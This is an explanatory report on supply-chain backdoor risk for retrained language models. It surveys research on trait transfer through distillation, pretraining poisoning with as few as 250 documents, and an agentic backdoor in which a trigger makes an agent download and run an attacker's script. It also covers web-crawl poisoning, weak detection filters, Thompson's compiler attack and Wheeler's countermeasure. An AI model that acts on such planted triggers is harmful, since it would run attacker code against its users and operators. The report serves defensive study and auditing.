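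### Choosing a student

Filtering the teacher's text is not enough to protect the student. Traits still passed through data that researchers had reduced to numbers, and through ordinary answers screened by a model that had been given the trait to look for.

The most dangerous student is a copy of the model the supplier started from. It may also be the most convenient, because many suppliers fine-tune a public base model that the buyer can download too. In the number experiments, choosing a separately trained student removes most of the effect. It gives much less protection when the teacher writes ordinary text, which is what a buyer would use. Draganov and colleagues found rates of up to 96 per cent in such students after training them entirely on the biased teacher's answers, much as in a normal distillation.

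None of these language-model studies trained a student from random weights, so how much risk remains for such a student is unknown. In Tang and colleagues' on-policy experiments, Pythia models very early in pretraining acquired almost no preference from any teacher, but they could do so soon afterwards. A new student might therefore pick up little of the bias at first and more of it later, as it learns language from the same teacher.

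A buyer can at least copy the researchers' use of controls by distilling a second, trusted teacher on the same prompts and comparing the two students. Always-active traits are easier to find this way than a backdoor because any relevant question can reveal them, but somebody still has to think of a relevant question.

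## Poisoning experiments and the trust that moves to data and tools

A buyer who retrains independently uses nothing from the supplier, but still has to trust the people who wrote the training documents, mostly strangers on the web. It also has to trust those who wrote the data filters, training code and compilers, and those who designed the chips. Any of them could plant a backdoor. A buyer who spends $3 million on retraining may therefore have replaced one supplier it did not fully trust with millions of people it has never heard of. Anyone can publish a web page, so many of these people may lack the supplier's incentive to protect a reputation.

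### From a share of the data to 250 documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in each model's training data. Each poisoned document was an ordinary passage followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 it worked on models of every size, and they still wrote normally when the trigger was absent. It worked on the largest models even though they were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens.

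Earlier researchers measured the danger as a percentage of the training data. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues (2023) that an attacker could alter up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's text, or about 0.27 per cent of Dolma, an open pretraining dataset. In 2024 Yiming Zhang and colleagues (not the team behind the transfer-learning study) planted backdoors by controlling 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data. If attackers needed a fixed percentage, large models would be safer than small ones because they train on more text. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1 per cent is 260 million tokens, about 600 times the amount of text in the 250 documents.

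The figure of 250 applies to a narrow behaviour. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it without post-training, but a model that produces nonsense is more of a nuisance than a covert threat. They found the same pattern in two smaller experiments. In one, a Pythia model learned to switch from English to German. In the other, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to answer harmful requests when the prompt contained a trigger, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. More complicated behaviour may need more poison. They did not test whether the pretraining backdoors would survive realistic post-training, and further clean training slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

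### Poison that survives post-training

Before 2026, the evidence on whether backdoors survive later training was mixed. Yiming Zhang and colleagues found that backdoors designed to produce gibberish survived fine-tuning and preference training, but the larger models in that study had trained on unusually little text for their size. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) found that backdoors survived safety training better in larger models, but they had planted those backdoors by fine-tuning rather than through pretraining data.

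Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, followed a more dangerous behaviour from pretraining to the finished agent. They pretrained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1 per cent of it poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that carries out tasks by typing commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent download and run a script from the attacker's web address, so the attacker could change what the script did at any time.

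One trigger was a string of ten rare characters, which an attacker would have to put somewhere the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear in a user's own request. The table shows how often the final agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries at the same prompt.

| Parameters | File-path trigger | Rare-string trigger |
|---|---|---|
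| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These figures come from poisoned documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software change. Documents that imitated conversations with an agent were much less effective, reaching only 3.2 per cent with the file-path trigger in the largest model. The backdoor did not lower the models' scores on ordinary tasks, and the models almost never issued the command without a trigger.

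Scoring 32 tries together makes the attack look stronger than scoring a single try would. An agent that issued the command on 8 per cent of tries could reach 92.7 per cent. The attack also used far more than 250 documents, since 0.1 per cent of the data was about 500,000 documents, judging by the paper's counts. When the team cut the number to 2,500, using the rare string, the rate fell from 20 to 1.4 per cent in a single run. The team did not test smaller amounts with the file path. So there is good evidence that a harmful backdoor can survive clean post-training and that 250 documents can plant a simple one, but neither study shows that 250 documents can plant a harmful backdoor that survives clean post-training.

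Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found the opposite trend with model size. Their poison had no trigger and favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. At 0.1 per cent of the data, it shifted the preferences of pretrained models by about 19 percentage points. After clean fine-tuning, the shift was 7.4 points in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest, which had 1.3 billion parameters. The trends may differ because clean fine-tuning can affect a general preference, which is always active, but seldom touches behaviour that needs a trigger. More fine-tuning does not reliably solve the problem either. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reports that extra clean training weakened a backdoor in an agent with 7 billion parameters, but simply continuing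 on the same data did not eliminate it.

### Getting poison into a web crawl

An attacker who posts text on the web does not know whether it will reach anyone's training data. Graf and colleagues estimated the chance for comments on other people's web pages. They found comment sections on 3.4 per cent of the pages they sampled from a recent crawl. The software that extracts text from web pages kept 71.9 per cent of the comments they inserted in simulation, and 5.5 per cent of those passed the filters used for Olmo 3's pretraining data. The chance for a randomly chosen page is therefore

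$$0.034\times0.719\times0.055\approx0.13\ \text{per cent}.$$

At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the final dataset would have to try about 190,000 pages. Most of those pages have no comment section, so the attacker would post only about 6,300 comments, which one person could do with automated software.

This estimate probably overstates what an attacker could do, since many sites block automated posting and the team tested nothing on live websites. The comments also averaged only 37.5 words, while the poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment averaged 1,680 tokens. Nobody has shown that 250 short comments, each surrounded by other people's text, would plant a backdoor.

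### Searching 332 million documents

The pretraining data for Gensyn's model show how hard it would be to find so few documents. According to *OPEN-1B*, the dataset contains 332.2 million documents, so 250 poisoned ones would be fewer than one in a million. A buyer who read a random sample of 100,000 would find at least one with probability

$$1-\left(1-\frac{250}{332{,}200{,}000}\right)^{100{,}000}\approx7\ \text{per cent}.$$

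The documents average 1,356 tokens, or roughly 1,000 words. At five minutes per document, one person would need more than four years of full-time work to read the sample. For a 95 per cent chance, the buyer would need to read about 4 million documents, which would take nearly 170 years. Readers would also have to recognise the poison, which is harder when it looks like a dull note about a software change than when it is random gibberish.

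Gensyn did not attempt such a search. It combined four public datasets whose filters mostly remove duplicates and low-quality text. Its own filters removed empty documents, code files that were too large or lacked a permissive licence, and, in one of the four datasets, web pages that a classifier did not rate as educational. Graf and colleagues point out that such filters are not designed to detect deliberate poisoning.

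Filters built to find poisoned data have performed poorly in recent tests, most of which used the smaller datasets typical of fine-tuning. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested a filter that flags text another model finds hard to predict. When the filter was set to discard up to 5 per cent of clean examples, it caught 2.8 per cent of the poisoned ones in one task and none in two others. The poisoned text was easier to predict than the clean text. Flagging the most predictable text would have worked much better in the two tasks where the filter caught nothing, but a buyer would have to know that in advance. If the filter performed on Gensyn's dataset as it did in the first task, it would discard up to 16.6 million clean documents to catch seven of the 250 poisoned ones.

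*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three detectors of unusual text and a language model that judged each example. Most configurations found none of the poisoned examples, although these made up about 2 per cent of the data. Zhang and colleagues tested six methods on images, which caught between 0 and 72 per cent of the images poisoned with a small patch. *GradSentry* (2026), which proposes its own filter, gives one reason for such failures. Many detectors compare examples with one another, which works badly when clean examples greatly outnumber poisoned ones, in an extreme case by a million to one.

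Even a good filter only makes the attack more expensive. If it catches a share $r$ of the poisoned documents, an attacker who wants 250 to get through has to submit

$$\frac{250}{1-r}.$$

A filter that caught 99 per cent would therefore force the attacker to submit 25,000 documents. That is a real obstacle, but an attacker who can run the same filter can rewrite the documents until they pass. Developers of open datasets publish their filters, which helps attackers as well as auditors.

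### What vetting can mean

No buyer can read everything, so vetting has to depend mainly on where the documents came from. A provenance record lists each document's source, its collection date and, ideally, who could have changed it. A buyer can use these records to exclude pages where anyone can post without an account. Graf and colleagues also suggest removing comments before training and comparing copies of a page from different dates to find text added later.

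When a developer publishes only the web addresses of its training documents, an attacker can buy an expired domain and put new text there. Publishing a hash of each original document would let others detect the substitution, but a matching hash does not show that the text is harmless.

Restricting the sources removes more risk but also more data. Web pages provide 80 per cent of the tokens in Gensyn's dataset. Without them, about 90 billion tokens would remain, mostly code and scientific text. That is enough to train a small model, but the model would contain much less information about everyday subjects. Some risk would also remain, because strangers write public code too.

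A buyer could also train separate models on several independent datasets and compare their behaviour, since a backdoor from one dataset should not appear in models trained on the others. This multiplies the cost, and large public datasets are not fully independent. Graf and colleagues report that Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, supplies all the documents in two widely used datasets, DCLM and FineWeb, and 97 per cent of those available for Olmo 3. A poisoned page in the archive could therefore end up in all three. The buyer would also have to distinguish a backdoor from the ordinary differences between honest training runs, which can be large.

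### Data written by another model

Many training recipes now include text written by a language model. A buyer who trains on such text is doing sequence distillation and takes on the same risks. The model that wrote the text becomes an untrusted teacher, and reading the text may not reveal every trait the student will pick up, because some traits pass through text that shows no sign of them.

Some developers also have a model rewrite web pages to improve their quality, which removes some of the poison. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed the signal from unnatural poison, such as text designed to produce gibberish, but about two-thirds of the false claims in more natural poison survived. The rules that Hu and colleagues hid in ordinary prose might survive too, though neither team tested this. Rewriting therefore gives a buyer some protection against poison planted by strangers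 on the web, but the buyer has to trust the model that does the rewriting.

The same problem arises when a model only labels the data. In the image experiments of *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, the attacker poisoned the teacher by changing only the labels of training images that already contained a certain natural pattern. The resulting backdoor used parts of the network that ordinary images also activate, so it passed to a student that learned from the teacher's answers to clean images.

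### Thompson's compiler

Even with clean data, the buyer would still have to trust the software. A compiler translates human-readable source code into the machine code that a computer runs. Ken Thompson's *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) explains how a compiler can hide an attack that doesn't appear in any source code.

Thompson first changed a compiler's source code so that the compiler would recognise the Unix login program and add a secret password to it. Anybody who read the compiler's source code would have noticed this, so he added a second change that made the compiler recognise its own source code and insert both changes again. After compiling this version once, he could delete both changes from the source code. Anyone who used the compiled version to compile the clean source code would get another compiler with the same attack. Thompson concluded that reading source code cannot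 protect a user from an untrusted compiler, and that the same trick in a chip's built-in instructions would be almost impossible to detect.

Criminals have used simpler versions. In a University of Oslo thesis, Skrimstad describes two real compiler attacks, XcodeGhost and W32/Induc, and builds a self-copying attack on the compiler for Google's Go language.

*ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) showed that a neural network compiler, which turns a trained model into a program for a particular chip, can insert a backdoor after training. No check of the training data or the training run would find it. According to the abstract quoted in Schneier on Security's *Inserting a Backdoor into a Machine-Learning System* (2022), some of these backdoors can be reliably detected only at the stage where the attacker inserts them. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025) studies related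 weaknesses in deep learning compilers. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, cites incident reports about model files in which the hidden trigger appeared only when software saved the model to disk. A buyer who retrains carefully could therefore still introduce a backdoor when compiling or saving the model.

### Wheeler's reply

Wheeler (2010), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, develops a test for Thompson's attack from an idea that Henry Spencer posted in 1998. Suppose that compiler A is under suspicion, and that its developers say they made it by compiling its published source code with A itself. The tester also needs a second compiler, T, from an unrelated developer, and then takes three steps:

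1. Compile A's source code with T. The result, B, should behave exactly as A is supposed to, although its machine code looks different because T translated it.
2. Compile A's source code again, this time with B. Call the result C.
3. Compare C with A, bit by bit.

If A matches its source code, A and B do the same job and must turn that source code into the same file, so C is identical to A. If A contains anything extra, C will differ. A cannot interfere, because it never runs during the test. T can contain attacks, as long as none would affect A in the same way, so a successful attacker would have to corrupt two unrelated compilers. Wheeler's dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009), gives a formal proof and demonstrates the test on four compilers, including the widely used GCC.

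A match shows only that the compiler corresponds to its source code. Someone still has to check that source code for anything malicious, just as the buyer still has to check the data after a training run is replayed.

Buyers can run the test themselves on any compiler in their training software that has published source code and gives repeatable results. Much GPU software is closed-source, but Wheeler points out that a trusted organisation could test a proprietary program privately and publish only the hashes.

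Training is a kind of compiling, with the data and recipe as the source code and the weights as the machine code. If the recipe fixes every rounding step, a buyer can train with two unrelated sets of tools and compare the weights directly. Wheeler's second compilation is unnecessary because two correct implementations should give identical weights. For OPEN-1B, this comparison would require an independently written version of Gensyn's library.

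The test fails with ordinary training software. Wheeler requires a compiler that gives the same output every time, and warns that it is extremely difficult to show that differences between two files are harmless when an attacker may have caused them. Compiled files may differ by as little as a date stamp. Training runs that nobody has tampered with differ far more, as the DataDecide reruns showed, so a tester could not tell whether a corrupt compiler or ordinary rounding had caused a particular difference.

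Using different tools still has some value. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* suggests repeating important training jobs at cloud companies that do not cooperate with one another, and comparing checkpoints for anomalies. With ordinary arithmetic, this could expose crude tampering, but not a small edit. Wheeler also recommends choosing a T that is older than A, because T's developers could hardly have planned an attack on a compiler that did not exist yet. Old text is preferable for the same reason, since an archive from before chatbots became common contains none of their output, provided the buyer can verify its age.

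### Weaknesses that nobody planted

A model may still respond to triggers even if nobody has tampered with the data, tools or chips used to make it. In *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Cheng and colleagues examined 54 ordinary models from trusted sources, such as the official PyTorch website. They found 315 weaknesses that work like backdoors, with at least one in every model. They counted a weakness if a single kind of change to the inputs made the model misclassify most of them as a chosen class, without changing how a person would classify them.

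A patch covering 0.9 per cent of the picture made one image classifier choose the same wrong class for 93.8 per cent of 50,000 test images. Researchers had used a patch five times as large to plant a backdoor in another model. Adding the word "tomatoes" to film reviews could make a classifier misjudge 90 per cent of the test reviews in two collections. Tao and colleagues attribute these weaknesses mainly to the composition of the training data. Existing defences mostly target planted backdoors and worked less well against these weaknesses.

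Clean training can therefore still produce a model with triggers, so finding a trigger that works does not prove that the supplier cheated. Unlike the trigger for a planted backdoor, these triggers are not known to anyone in advance. An attacker has to search for one, which in this study required access to the model. A buyer who retrains a model and keeps the weights private makes that search harder than it would be with a public model. The study covered only classifiers, so it is not clear how common such weaknesses are in models that write text or carry out tasks.

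### Why moving the trust may still be a gain

Most of the dependence on tools exists even without retraining. A buyer who downloads the supplier's model needs compilers, drivers and chips to run it, and the supplier needed its own to train it. Retraining also makes the buyer responsible for the data and the training software.

Data have a great advantage over weights because people can read them. A poisoned document from Hu and colleagues' experiment states the trigger and the command in plain English, whereas a trained network spreads the same rule over billions of numbers that nobody knows how to interpret. If somebody discovers a trigger, a buyer with the data can search for the documents that contain it, see who published them and retrain without them, which a buyer with only the weights cannot do.

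People can also share the work of checking the data. One buyer would have far too much to read in the 4 million documents needed for a 95 per cent chance of finding poison, but 1,000 organisations could read 4,000 each and use the same hashes to confirm that they were all checking the same dataset. Souly and colleagues add that the attacker must choose the poison before defenders examine the data, and that defenders can take as long as they like and use methods the attacker never saw. A supplier who secretly edits the weights leaves no similar record for defenders to examine.

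An outsider who posts poisoned text on the web is also in a weaker position than a dishonest supplier, who can adjust the weights directly and test the backdoor before delivery. The outsider does not know who will collect the text, how it will be filtered or how the buyer will train the model.

These advantages depend on somebody checking the data. If every buyer downloads the same crawl without reading it and assumes that the others have checked it, retraining mainly rules out tampering by the supplier. Reading the data also won't catch everything. Souly and colleagues cite work by Bouaziz and colleagues (2025), who taught a model to respond to particular prompts that never appeared in its training data, so searching the data for those prompts would not find the documents responsible.

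Hu and colleagues conclude that nobody can guarantee clean data and that controlling what an agent may do is more practical. They recommend running the agent in an isolated environment with few permissions and having a person or a separate program approve risky commands. Such controls would limit the damage from a backdoor whether it came from the supplier, a web page or a compiler.
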